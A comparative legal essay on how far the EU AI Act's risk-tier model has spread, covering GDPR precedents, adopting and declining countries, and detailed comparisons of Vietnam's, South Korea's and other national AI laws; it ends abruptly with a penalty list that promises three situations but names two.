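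Fox and Heller (2000), in *Corporate Governance Lessons from Russian Enterprise Fiascoes*, put more weight on the conditions at privatisation, when the state created firms with untenable boundaries and allocated shares to insiders. If they are right, a home-grown company law might have failed as well. So Russia is weak evidence that borrowing causes failure, though it is fairly good evidence that adapting a borrowed text is not enough to make it work. The Russian statute at least gave votes to outside shareholders, who had a reason to use them. When a provider assesses its own system under the EU's AI Act, the people the system might harm have no comparable role.

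A borrowed rule can also survive through a change in meaning. In 1950, during the American-led occupation, Japan added a duty of loyalty to its company law. In American law this duty forbids directors to put their own interests before the company's, while the separate duty of care concerns competence and diligence. Taoka (2019), in *Shaping and Re-shaping the Duty of Loyalty in Japanese Law*, reports that Japan's Supreme Court treated the provision in 1970 as merely restating the duty of care. Taoka adds that this remark may not count as precedent, since the case concerned a political donation, not a conflict of interest. But in 2008 the court held that directors with no conflict of interest had breached both duties by carelessly financing a third party. Japan has effective courts and counts as a receptive transplant, so the change of meaning that Legrand and Teubner would expect is not confined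 to countries with weak institutions.

### How far the GDPR spread

Data protection is the nearest precedent for AI law because other countries have borrowed from the EU in both fields, and the EU's privacy regulation, the GDPR, also binds many foreign companies. Greenleaf counted 172 countries with data privacy laws by March 2025 (*172 countries with data privacy laws*, 2025). An average of 3.3 countries a year had adopted one since Sweden passed the first national law in 1973, and the average rose to 5.4 a year after 2020.

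Simpson's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory* gives a newer figure from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, whose directory lists data protection frameworks in 179 of 240 jurisdictions and drafts under consideration in another eight. An earlier edition, which Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey describe in *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*, already included laws from late 2024. New legislation can hardly explain most of the increase between the editions, since Greenleaf's *Global data privacy laws 2025* found only 12 new countries in 2023 and 2024 together. The totals depend heavily on what the compilers count as a law and as a jurisdiction.

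None of these figures is a count of GDPR copies, because many of the laws are older than the GDPR and the number that resemble it depends on how much resemblance one requires. Some governments openly acknowledge the GDPR's influence. Albania's 2024 statute, for example, explicitly says that it aligns with the GDPR, according to CEPA, a think tank that maps GDPR-style laws.

Le, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Global norms and regional innovation*, look at what was copied in six members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. Malaysia, Singapore and the Philippines legislated before the GDPR, drawing on common law and international guidelines, and Malaysia and Singapore later amended their laws in its direction. Singapore, for instance, added compulsory notification of data breaches and a right to move one's data to another service. Thailand and Indonesia followed the GDPR more directly.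 Consent requirements and individual rights spread widely across the region, but supervision varied much more:

| Country | First general data protection rules | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 2010 | A commissioner accountable to a ministry |
| Singapore | 2012 | A commission accountable to a ministry |
| Philippines | 2012 | An independent commission, attached to a ministry for policy coordination |
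| Thailand | 2019 | One committee for policy and another for enforcement |
| Indonesia | 2022 | The communications ministry, with a separate agency still pending in 2025 |
| Vietnam | 2023 | A cybersecurity department of the Ministry of Public Security |

The GDPR requires independent supervisors partly so they can act against the state. Vietnam instead gave the role to a ministry responsible for state security. Malaysia exempted its federal and state governments from its own privacy law, and Indonesia required public bodies to keep their data in the country. Indonesia has since moved closer to the European model. Simpson lists it among the countries with new privacy agencies.

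Most of this fits Kahn-Freund's expectation that countries that borrow a law will change the parts that distribute power. But the rights sometimes changed too. Vietnam's 2025 statute gives individuals six obligations alongside their rights, including protecting their own data and helping to spread data protection skills.

Vietnam's experience also shows that a country can copy a right without giving people a way to use it. Its 2023 decree mentioned rights to complain, sue and seek damages, but created no dedicated procedure for any of them. According to Le and colleagues, the government itself judged that the decree did not enable citizens to exercise their rights in practice, and this judgment led to the 2025 statute.

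Maximum fines differ widely too. Thailand's is 5 million baht (about €132,000), Singapore's is 10 percent of a company's annual turnover, and the GDPR's is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. European authorities had issued more than €5.88 billion in GDPR fines by the end of 2024. Le and colleagues compare legal texts and institutions, so they identify who may punish companies in Southeast Asia but don't measure how often companies are punished.

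### The reward for similar law

The GDPR gives other countries a reason to copy it that the AI Act does not. In an adequacy decision, the European Commission recognises that a country's protection of personal data is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Companies can then send data there from Europe without additional safeguards. Without such a decision, they usually need Commission-approved contract clauses or binding internal rules, and must check whether local law, especially on government access to data, undermines these safeguards. The exceptions are narrow and suit only occasional transfers.

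The Commission considers the text of a country's law, how it is enforced, the country's respect for human rights and the rule of law, and whether the supervisor is effective and independent. This scrutiny can lead countries to change their institutions as well as their laws. South Korea's privacy commission lacked sufficient independence and enforcement powers when the country first sought an adequacy decision. The legislature strengthened that body in 2020, and the Commission granted the decision the following year. A country can also lose recognition. In its 2020 *Schrems II* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the arrangement for data transfers to the United States because American surveillance law allowed disproportionate access to Europeans' data.

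Trade agreements add some pressure. The EU's agreement with Vietnam, in force since 2020, commits both sides to a "high level of protection" for personal data.

A country that copies the AI Act's tiers gets no comparable benefit. A Brazilian company selling a CV-screening tool in Europe must meet the EU's requirements whether or not Brazil has similar ones. The Act does let assessors from a country that has an agreement with the EU do the work of notified bodies, but such an agreement recognises the assessors, not the country's AI law. These agreements also matter little for most systems on the high-risk list, because their providers assess themselves. Without an adequacy decision to win, a government has less reason to build an independent AI regulator, and the Commission has less leverage over a regulator that exists only in law. The number of countries with privacy laws is therefore a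 poor guide to how many will adopt risk tiers.

Earlier privacy laws may make some borrowed AI rules easier to apply. Officials who already handle profiling and impact assessments will recognise parts of the high-risk regime, and Berkowitz and colleagues considered this kind of familiarity important. The officials will have less experience with technical standards and testing AI systems.

Colombia copied a code that Spanish merchants were already using, and Thailand copied the GDPR after European regulators had begun to enforce it. Legislators who borrow the AI Act's high-risk duties, by contrast, are copying rules that Europe has yet to apply to the listed uses, so they have no European enforcement record to learn from. If the duties fail in a recipient country, it will be difficult to tell whether the cause was the transfer or the original design. The older laws also did not have to classify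 a product whose uses its maker could not list, so their history provides no direct evidence on whether use-based tiers can govern general-purpose models.

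## Who copied the risk tiers, who declined, and why

Most countries now have a data privacy law, but few have a law that sorts AI systems into risk tiers. The exact number depends on what counts as a copy of the EU's AI Act, so that definition has to come first.

### What counts as a borrowed law

A foreign law may resemble the AI Act without being based on it. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) points out that two legislatures may respond independently to the same problem, especially when the technology is new to both. To show influence, it suggests checking which text came first and tracing how European ideas reached the drafters. The relevant European text is the Commission's 2021 proposal, because foreign drafters could work from it long before the EU adopted the final version.

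Shared vocabulary is weak evidence of copying. The OECD, the G7 and the Council of Europe have all worked on AI principles or rules, so a drafter can find the language of risk and trustworthiness in several places. The origin of individual duties can also be unclear. A foreign rule that chatbots must identify themselves may come from the EU, but California passed such a rule in 2018.

An official's acknowledgement of EU influence is stronger evidence, but it doesn't prove that a country copied the tiers. Siegmann and Anderljung report that the rapporteur for an early AI bill in Brazil's lower house named the EU's efforts as the bill's main inspiration. Yet the bill took a largely sectoral approach and created no AI regulator.

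It is therefore reasonable to call a law borrowed if its drafters could have seen the European text, it attaches duties to tiers of risk, and there is some evidence of a link, either an acknowledged European source or wording so close that coincidence is unlikely. A law without such evidence may still be a copy.

The rule excludes companies that must follow the AI Act because they sell in Europe, since a Korean exporter's compliance is not evidence that South Korea's parliament copied the Act. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, complains that people use "the Brussels effect" loosely for several things, and lists the Act's extraterritorial reach as a separate effect.

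Norway is also a separate case. It is incorporating the AI Act into its own law, but it belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), which gives Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein access to the EU's internal market in return for taking on new internal-market legislation. These countries can formally refuse a law, but the EU may then suspend the related part of the EEA agreement. Countries negotiating to join the EU have even less choice, since members must apply EU law. Adoption under these conditions shows how much a country values access to the European market, but is weak evidence of whether the tiers would appeal to a legislature that was free to reject them.

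### The count in late 2026

Three countries have voluntarily enacted laws that probably meet the rule, and at least three others have considered bills that would.

| Country | Position | Evidence of a European source |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Enacted December 2025 | State news agency names the EU as a model |
| Peru | Enacted 2023, updated 2025 | Outside analysts see the European design in it |
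| South Korea | Passed December 2024 | Outside analysts see partial borrowing |
| Brazil | Senate approved a bill in 2024; still in the lower house | Legislators said they were drawing on the EU |
| Chile | Bill under consideration | Outside analysts call it EU-inspired |
| Argentina | Bill before Congress since 2024 | Outside analysts describe it as modelled on the Act |
| Canada | Bill lapsed | Outside analysts see a parallel with the Act |
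| Norway | Incorporating the Act | Obligation under the EEA |
| Japan, United Kingdom, Switzerland, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand | No general risk-tier law | Not applicable |

The evidence of borrowing is clearest for Vietnam, whose National Assembly passed its AI law on 10 December 2025 by 429 votes out of 434. According to the state news agency's report, *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (VietnamPlus, 2025), the law's safeguards for high-risk systems draw on EU and South Korean models, while its measures to promote the industry resemble Japan's. South Korea had probably borrowed from the EU, so some European ideas may have reached Vietnam through South Korea.

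The evidence linking Peru's and South Korea's laws to the EU's comes from comparisons by outsiders. Anda Bologa, a researcher at CEPA, singles out Peru for laws that resemble the EU's. Bologa sees a looser resemblance in South Korea's law, which uses the EU's language of risk and transparency but omits its heavy checks before a system goes on sale. South Korea would not belong on the list if a law had to include those checks as well as the tiers.

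The pending bills may never pass. Brazil's is the furthest advanced, but it has stalled. In June 2026 the president of the Chamber of Deputies said the text was still being drafted and depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). In July, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (Startupi, 2026) reported that Congress had put off the vote until after the elections. The bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November (Caldero, 2026, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*). Argentina's Congress started debating a bill in August 2024. The *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker* (International Association of Privacy Professionals, last updated January 2026) describes that bill as modelled "in the spirit of the EU AI Act".

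Several other countries might belong in the table, so the number of borrowers could be somewhat higher than three. Kazakhstan's AI law requires labels on deepfakes and gives people a right to know when AI is used to make decisions about them, according to Comparitech's *AI legislation*. Both duties resemble European ones, but neither is distinctive enough to show that it was copied from Europe. El Salvador and Taiwan also have AI laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts drafts from Kenya and Nigeria among the most demanding for providers in its sample.

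Only three of the 28 jurisdictions besides the EU in IAPP's tracker, about a ninth, have copied the risk tiers. But the AI Act is little more than two years old, and privacy laws took decades to spread, so it is too early to conclude from the number of adopters that the Act will spread less. The refusals are more informative, since some of those governments considered binding rules and decided against them.

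### The forecasts of 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, when the Act was still a proposal. They thought other countries would probably adopt parts of it, and described four ways this could happen. Governments might copy the EU's approach because they expected it to serve their own goals. The EU might spread its ideas through international standards bodies and negotiations. Companies that already complied might lobby for the same rules in their home countries. Finally, the EU might reward countries that copied it, for instance through trade terms.

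Three enacted laws are enough to satisfy a forecast that parts of a law will spread, so the more specific expectations are a better test. Their record is mixed. Siegmann and Anderljung considered the risk-based approach reasonably likely to spread, and it is the element the adopters share. They were less confident about the Act's overall structure, because countries such as the United Kingdom and Brazil seemed to prefer leaving AI to existing regulators. They were right about the United Kingdom, but Brazil's Senate later approved a bill with tiers.

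They also thought countries that trade heavily with the EU were particularly likely to copy, since incompatible rules would hinder trade. The United Kingdom and Switzerland are among the EU's largest trading partners, and both have declined so far. A likely explanation is that a country with no general AI law has no incompatible rules, so its exporters can follow the AI Act when they sell in the EU and ignore it at home.

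Siegmann and Anderljung expected China to borrow more readily than the United States, as it had in areas such as competition law and chemical safety. They also noted that China had begun to regulate recommendation algorithms and deepfakes on its own, which left less room for European influence. Neither country has adopted the tiers nationally. Mulrenan (2026), in *South Korea hopes to become AI leader*, writes that China had not enacted a law directly targeting AI by March 2026, and the Trump administration has instructed American agencies to remove barriers to the technology.

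Alex Engler made a more cautious forecast in 2022 in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact, but a limited Brussels Effect*. He also observed that EU lawmakers were citing the expected influence abroad as a reason to pass the Act quickly. So far the outcome is closer to Engler's forecast, although the two forecasts differed more in degree than in direction.

The EU then undercut the forecast by delaying its own rules. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems on the EU's list now start in December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products in August 2028. PPC Land's *Asia's AI laws are finally here and they couldn't be more different* reports that South Korea's law took effect on 22 January 2026 and Vietnam's on 1 March. Every government that has copied the high-risk tier so far did so before any results existed,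 which Siegmann and Anderljung call "imitation". They reserve "learning" for cases where a government copies a policy that has proved successful elsewhere.

The delay also weakened the Act's influence through companies, since few have yet had to pay to comply with the high-risk duties. In July 2026, Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reported findings that the Act's effect on firms abroad was visible but "not yet broad-based", and strongest where firms gained commercially from aligning with it.

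The effect on companies may also stay limited after the duties begin. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that companies can split AI compliance by country more easily than they could split privacy compliance. To meet the GDPR, firms had to rebuild the infrastructure that handled personal data, and then had little reason to keep a weaker version elsewhere. An AI provider can sell the same trained model everywhere and prepare the full documentation only for European customers. The exception may be the most capable general-purpose models, because the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for them apply to the model itself. If that argument is right, companies will create little demand for copies of the high-risk tier, the part of the Act that legislatures have mostly borrowed.

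### Two explanations for the slow spread

Bologa argues that the AI Act has inspired few countries, and finds only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. The article is out of date on Canada, whose bill lapsed in January 2025, and it leaves out Vietnam, Chile and Argentina. Its general point still holds, because most of the large economies it names still have no comparable law.

Bologa gives several reasons. Even European lawyers find the Act hard to understand because it combines product-safety checks, tests for fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one statute. The EU also moved ahead of the OECD, the G7 and the Council of Europe, which were still developing their own approaches. Companies face much of the cost before they can sell anything. Bologa adds that governments broadly agree that privacy needs protection, but many expect more benefit than harm from AI.

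The argument about cost is partly right. The Commission estimated that its proposal would add 6 to 10 percent to investment in high-risk systems, and a study it commissioned put the increase at up to 17 percent of development costs. But Bologa overstates the burden by claiming that start-ups must pay auditors before launch, since most providers of systems on the high-risk list assess their own compliance. A government might still reject the Act because it is seen as expensive, whatever the true cost.

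Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, looks to the Act's structure for an explanation. Of its 113 articles, 44 deal with high-risk systems, and these mostly set up procedures that standards bodies and regulators will fill in later. Only one article contains the bans. Crum expects other countries to copy the bans more readily because they are concrete, and doubts that any will copy the whole structure, with its separate regimes for high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

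As an alternative to the Brussels Effect, Crum proposes "experimentalist governance", a theory from Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin. It describes independent governments that face the same uncertain problem. Each tries its own policy, watches what happens elsewhere and copies selectively. No government sets the rules for the rest, and the EU can learn from the others too.

Vietnam's mixture of European, Korean and Japanese models looks like this kind of selective copying. However, the theory assumes that governments learn from one another's results, and there are almost no results yet. It also allows for both convergence and lasting differences, so it is hard to imagine a pattern of adoption that would count against it. Crum was assessing what was likely to happen, before several of the laws took effect, so the analysis can't show how much copying there has been.

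The EU has also changed course under outside influence, apparently more from pressure than from learning. Semafor's *South Korea poised to trump EU in AI safety laws* (2026) attributes the EU's pause of some rules to the Trump administration. Crum also mentions American pressure, and similar demands from European companies and politicians.

### What adopters said they wanted

Governments usually borrow laws to save effort, to gain legitimacy, or in response to pressure or local advocates. The records of the AI laws support some of these explanations better than others.

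In Vietnam there is direct evidence of borrowing but only indirect evidence of the reason for it. The news agency's report describes what the law contains, and a state agency that names respected foreign models is also helping the government to present its law as respectable. MediaLaws' *Does Vietnam's AI Law signal a new model of AI governance* suggests several motives:

- A formal law offers foreign technology companies predictable rules, which helps Vietnam compete for investment with Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand.
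- Enforceable rules on AI help Vietnam to look like a reliable partner under its trade agreement with the EU.
- Early legislation supports the ambition of the Communist Party's leader, To Lam, that Vietnam should help to shape the global legal order.

The last of these has the best support because To Lam has stated the goal publicly, though as a general aim of foreign policy, not as a reason for choosing risk tiers. The trade motive is the analyst's interpretation, and it is weaker for AI than for privacy because there is no adequacy decision to win. Saving time is also plausible, since MediaLaws reports that the National Assembly passed 34 laws on the same day, and drafters working at that pace had good reason to start from foreign texts.

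South Korea's motive appears to be industrial. Mulrenan reports that the government hopes its law will strengthen the country's claim to regional leadership and help it become a global power in AI. Bologa notes that the law comes with tax breaks and research funds, which suggests that the government was serious about this goal.

Familiarity gives Latin American countries a different reason to look to Europe. Digital Watch's *Latin American AI proposals draw on EU risk-based regulation* summarises an International Bar Association analysis in which legal experts said the EU model fits the region's existing approach to data protection and cybersecurity. Brazil's data protection law, for example, already followed the GDPR. Local lawyers who advise on European-style privacy rules may also advocate European-style AI rules and gain from them, though the analysis doesn't test this. The same experts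 warned, however, that duties on documentation, testing and incident reporting could overwhelm regulators and small companies.

There is little evidence that the EU forced anyone outside its legal order to adopt the tiers. Siegmann and Anderljung were unsure how much difference the EU's incentives would make, and the records of Vietnam, South Korea and Latin America contain no example of the EU making a benefit conditional on a risk-tier law. The EU has promoted the Act as a model, which is a much weaker form of influence.

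### The countries that declined

Japan has legislated on AI without adopting the tiers. IAPP's *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker highlights and takeaways* describes its AI Promotion Act, in force since June 2025, as a light-touch law that encourages companies to cooperate with the government. Bologa contrasts the European approach with Japan's, which lets firms release products and monitor them as they go. Japan has also become a model itself, since Vietnam's news agency compared the parts of the Vietnamese law that support industry to the Japanese approach.

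Singapore has preferred flexible governance to binding general rules, though Siegmann and Anderljung found EU language in its national AI strategy. New Zealand's AI principles expressly drew on guidelines from the European Commission's expert group. Siegmann and Anderljung wondered in 2022 whether this sharing of ideas would lead to similar regulation, but it has not in either country. Schwab and colleagues found a similar gap between policy language and binding law in twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas examined, such as risk assessment and incident reporting, but only 22 percent of all the provisions were in binding law.

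Switzerland and Norway are both outside the EU, depend heavily on its market, and belong to the European Free Trade Association, but only Norway is in the EEA. Switzerland has chosen to implement the Council of Europe's AI treaty through limited changes to existing laws. Bologa reports that Swiss authorities want to protect rights, keep the country an innovation hub, and make its rules compatible with the EU's so that Swiss firms don't suffer. The contrast suggests that legal obligation explains Norway's adoption better than trade does, though two countries can't prove a general rule.

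Australia came closer to adopting a high-risk tier. In 2024, according to IAPP's tracker, its industry department proposed mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings, and a parliamentary committee recommended a dedicated law with an independent regulator. In 2025, the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, warned against over-regulation. The January 2026 tracker lists a voluntary standard and a plan to increase investment and skills, but no bill.

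The United Kingdom has relied on existing regulators and sector-specific guidance since its 2021 AI strategy, but pressure for a general law has since grown. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both Houses of Parliament, calls for a bill that would classify AI by risk and impose heavier duties on higher-risk systems and models in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), published on 14 September. The committee also wants to ban some uses, possibly including subliminal techniques and some uses of biometric data, and to create a single independent regulator. It objects mainly that current law applies mostly when someone uses an AI system, and leaves regulators unable to test or block a system before release.

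The reasons governments give for declining are weak evidence of their real ones. Almost every government says it wants innovation, including those that adopted the tiers, so that aim can't explain their different choices. South Korea presents its law as a way to build a stronger industry, while Switzerland gives the same aim as a reason to avoid a law like the EU's. Much of the evidence about these governments' reasons also comes from analysts such as Bologa, who describe a country's general approach without showing what persuaded its ministers. Fear of American retaliation may have influenced some governments, but they have little to gain from admitting it.

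A change of policy can be more revealing, because it shows which arguments or events changed a government's mind. The United Kingdom may be such a case, but the committee can only recommend a bill, and ministers decide whether to introduce one. The committee's proposals combine bans with graded duties, as the AI Act does, but go further by requiring prior approval for some high-risk systems. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said that no country in the world had an approach to AI regulation that was "fit for purpose", and he did not present the EU as an example to follow.

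## How five national texts compare with the European original

Laws that share the EU's vocabulary can still differ on who writes the high-risk list, who checks a system before sale and what happens to a company that ignores the rules. The table compares five national texts with the AI Act on these points. It includes Kazakhstan because its November 2025 law contains risk levels and a list of bans as well as the duties on deepfakes and automated decisions. The Brazilian entries describe Bill 2338/2023 as the Senate passed it, and the lower house may still change it.

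| | Tiers | Who writes the high-risk list | Checks before sale | Regulator | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Banned, high, transparency, minimal | Parliament and Council; the Commission can add uses within eight areas | Conformity assessment, mostly by the provider | National authorities | €35 million or 7% of revenue | Bans apply; duties for listed uses start in December 2027 |
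| Brazil | Banned ("excessive"), high, other | Congress; regulators can update it | Impact assessment by the developer or deployer | Data protection authority, coordinating sector regulators | R$50 million per breach; for companies, up to 2% of Brazilian revenue | Bill in the lower house |
| South Korea | High-impact; no banned tier | National Assembly; the government can add areas by decree | None compulsory by an outside body | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won | In force since January; the ministry is deferring most fines |
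| Vietnam | High, medium, low; separate list of prohibited acts | Prime minister | Conformity assessment, mostly by the provider | Ministry of Science and Technology | None set in the law | In force since March; first deadline for listed systems is March 2027 |
| Kazakhstan | High, medium, minimal; separate list of bans | No list of uses; the law defines levels by the consequences of failure | No EU-style conformity assessment | Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development | Fines set in a separate code | In force since January |
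| Peru | Banned, high, other | The executive, by decree | None by an outside body | Digital government secretariat in the prime minister's office | No AI-specific fine | In force; deadlines vary by sector |

In all four countries that have adopted a law, the ministry or prime minister's office that supervises it also has the job of promoting AI. The AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently, and only Brazil's bill proposes a comparable regulator. Kahn-Freund's argument predicts this kind of departure from the AI Act, since it affects who holds power. The argument explains the lists of uses less well, because it predicts fewer changes to them, and Vietnam rewrote its list almost completely.

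### Vietnam's bans and tiers

The Vietnamese government's draft was closer to the European model than the law that passed. According to VietNamNet, the draft had four risk levels, the highest of which was "unacceptable". A serious violation could cost an organisation 2 percent of its revenue from the previous year, or 2 percent of its global revenue if it broke the rules again. The Hanoi Times reports that the science minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, took the draft to the National Assembly's Standing Committee on 17 November 2025. The law the Assembly passed on 10 December had neither the top tier nor the revenue-based fines.

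The government's translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), shows that Article 7 still prohibits the four kinds of use that the draft called unacceptable: illegal acts, deception that seriously harms people, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, and falsified content that could seriously harm national security or public order. It also prohibits disabling human oversight and concealing information that the law requires companies to disclose.

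Unlike the AI Act, Article 7 mostly describes harmful purposes rather than particular practices. It does not mention social scoring, emotion recognition at work or in schools, or databases of faces scraped from the internet. The prohibition on using AI for acts that are already illegal adds little by itself. MediaLaws warns that officials could interpret undefined phrases such as "lawful rights and interests" expansively, especially alongside Vietnam's cybersecurity and national security laws. Companies may have to guess how an official would judge a product's harm under Article 7, whereas they can usually tell whether a European ban covers it.

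Much of the remaining text follows the European original closely. The definitions of provider and deployer are nearly the same. The medium tier covers systems that may confuse or manipulate people who do not realise they are dealing with AI, so it mostly presents the EU's transparency duties as a risk level. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep documentation and logs, and allow human intervention.

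These duties are looser than the European ones. For example, providers must ensure data quality only "within technical capacity", and need not reveal source code or detailed algorithms when they explain how a system works. The law also distinguishes developers from providers. According to MediaLaws, this distinction suits Vietnamese corporate groups in which one company builds a system and a sister company uses it, because their contracts can divide responsibility more precisely.

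In one respect the law offers more protection than the AI Act, under which injured people have no right to sue. If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the deployer must compensate the victim, unless the victim caused the damage intentionally or it was caused by events beyond anyone's control. The deployer can then seek reimbursement from the provider or developer.

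### The prime minister's list

Article 13 of the Vietnamese law lets the prime minister decide which systems are high-risk. Only systems on the prime minister's list carry the high-risk duties, according to *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems*, a July 2026 note by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins. The statute's general definition, which covers any system capable of significant harm to life, health or legitimate rights, therefore has little effect on a system that the list omits.

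The list appeared on 30 June 2026. LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) translates all 46 entries:

| Sector | Entries | Entries that need outside certification |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | 31 | 0 |
| Ethnic affairs and religion | 7 | 4 |
| Education | 3 | 0 |
| Healthcare | 2 | 1 |
| Banking | 2 | 0 |
| Judicial proceedings | 1 | 1 |

Twenty-five of the transport entries concern aircraft or airports, including systems that assign boarding gates, order fuel and detect debris on runways. No entry covers migration or the hiring and management of workers, although the EU's list includes both. Gate allocation is unlikely to threaten Vietnamese people more than automated hiring does. The imbalance probably reflects which ministries proposed entries and how detailed their proposals were.

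About two-thirds of the entries apply only if the system acts without human approval, confirmation or supervision. The credit entry, for example, covers a system that makes the final decision on loans above a threshold set by the State Bank, without independent approval by a credit officer. If an officer approves each loan, the system is no longer high-risk. Under the AI Act, the same system is high-risk even if an officer makes the final decision, because it profiles people.

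Vietnam's list greatly widens the loophole that worried Kaminski and Selbst, which is adding a human only to escape the high-risk duties. Basing those duties on whether a human is involved makes sense for aviation, where the main danger is a machine acting faster than anyone can correct it. It is less convincing for loans, since an officer who reviews hundreds of automated recommendations a day may accept them all.

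Vietnam's list also permits some practices that the EU prohibits. The AI Act bans systems that infer emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Vietnam's list includes systems that monitor pupils using facial recognition, gaze tracking or emotional data, and allows providers to assess these systems themselves. The AI Act also bans the use of biometric data to infer a person's race or religion. One Vietnamese entry covers systems that classify people by ethnicity, belief or religion so that officials can apply administrative measures to them. Such a system needs outside certification, which implies that it can be made safe enough to use. Article 7 might still prohibit a particular application, but it does not ban the whole practice.

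Self-assessment is the norm for the EU's list as well as Vietnam's, so MediaLaws exaggerates the difference when it presents Vietnam as avoiding the EU's third-party assessments. Vietnam requires outside certification for six of its 46 entries, four of them in ethnic affairs and religion. It also makes providers of medium-risk systems notify the science ministry, which the AI Act does not require for its transparency tier. The more serious problem for Vietnam is that guidance on how to carry out the assessments was still pending in June 2026, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026).

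### Putting the Vietnamese law into practice

By MediaLaws' count, 17 of the 35 articles in Vietnam's law leave details to the government. The EU's AI Act divides such work among several bodies, but Vietnam gives nearly all of it to the executive. Provincial governments can propose changes to the high-risk list, and the prime minister can amend it without returning to the National Assembly. This makes the law easy to update when the technology changes, but it also lets the prime minister remove a sector from the high-risk tier without a public vote.

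Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026, before most of the rules needed to apply it existed. Decree 142, in force from 1 May, explains how to classify a system by its possible harm, its sector, and the number of people affected or its connection to critical infrastructure. MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026) describes scale as the main criterion. The decree can exclude office tools, systems for internal use, some back-end processing and creative applications from the upper tiers.

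Providers classify their own systems, as they largely do in the EU. Nam Dương, in *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?*, explains that providers are legally responsible for the accuracy of the classification. The science ministry is to offer an electronic classification tool, but Index.vn reports that companies need not use it. For a medium-risk or high-risk system, the provider prepares a file on the system's purpose, users, data and safeguards, then notifies the ministry through a national portal. The portal issues an identification code automatically, so no official has to approve the classification before the system is used. Officials can inspect the system later and order the provider to reclassify it.

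Tilleke & Gibbins reported on 5 June, however, that the portal had not launched and the ministry had announced no formal alternative. Companies were therefore required to notify the government but had no official channel for doing so. The high-risk tier was also empty until the prime minister's list took effect on 15 August, five and a half months after the law did.

The decree sets firmer deadlines for reporting incidents. A provider or deployer must send a preliminary report within 72 hours of an urgent incident, or within five working days of any other serious one, and follow up within 15 days. Reportable incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, serious infringements of rights and disruption of essential services. These duties apply to AI systems in every tier, so they may be more useful than the high-risk list for finding unforeseen dangers.

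The law sets no maximum fine and requires the government to decide the sanctions. Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026) describes a government decree on the digital technology industry that caps fines for organisations at 200 million dong, or less than $8,000. The decree takes effect on 22 December, according to Báo Văn Hóa's *Vi phạm trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026). Whether it covers breaches of the AI law is unclear, because the offences that the government newspaper describes concern an industry database and the obstruction of lawful business, and the AI law removed the AI chapter from the digital technology statute. If the decree applies, its cap is a tenth of the 2 billion dong that the November draft set as the ordinary maximum for organisations.

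In Vietnam, listed systems already in operation on 15 August 2026, and those launched in the following six months, must comply with the high-risk duties before 1 March 2027. Existing systems in healthcare, education and finance have until 1 September 2027. Vietnam's high-risk tier will therefore start to operate about nine months before the EU's tier for listed uses, and could produce some of the first evidence on how such duties work.

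So far, the European wording has kept its function best in the transparency rules, while the high-risk tier has changed more. Much of the EU's high-risk list protects people from unfair decisions by employers, schools, banks and officials. Vietnam's list mainly covers machines that should not operate unsupervised, with a few administrative and financial decisions added. Controlling such machines is a reasonable aim for a safety law, but a lawyer who assumes that "high-risk" means the same in Vietnam as in the EU will often give the wrong advice.

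### South Korea's high-impact tier

South Korea's National Assembly merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act, which it passed on 26 December 2024. An earlier bill, based on the principle of allowing AI first and regulating it afterwards, lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024. The new Act imposes more duties but doesn't ban any use of AI.

Its main tier, high-impact AI, resembles the European high-risk list. Article 2 names ten areas, including energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities, medical devices, transport, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, the assessment of school pupils, and decisions such as hiring and lending. The government can add others by presidential decree. A system in one of these areas is high-impact only if it could significantly affect or endanger people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights. The company decides whether its system is high-impact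 and may ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm.

A company that offers a high-impact system must draw up a risk-management plan, explain the system's results as far as is technically feasible, protect users, provide for human oversight and keep records. These duties overlap considerably with the EU's. The main difference is that the company does not have to prove anything before it sells the system. Under the Act, companies need only try to obtain certification and to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. Government bodies should give preference to products that have had such an assessment, which may matter to companies that sell mainly to the state.

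The penalties are weak even by the standards of the other borrowed laws. Article 43 allows a fine of up to 30 million won, about $20,000, in three situations:

- A company fails to tell users in advance that a product uses high-impact or generative AI.
- A foreign company fails to appoint a representative in South Korea when the Act requires one.
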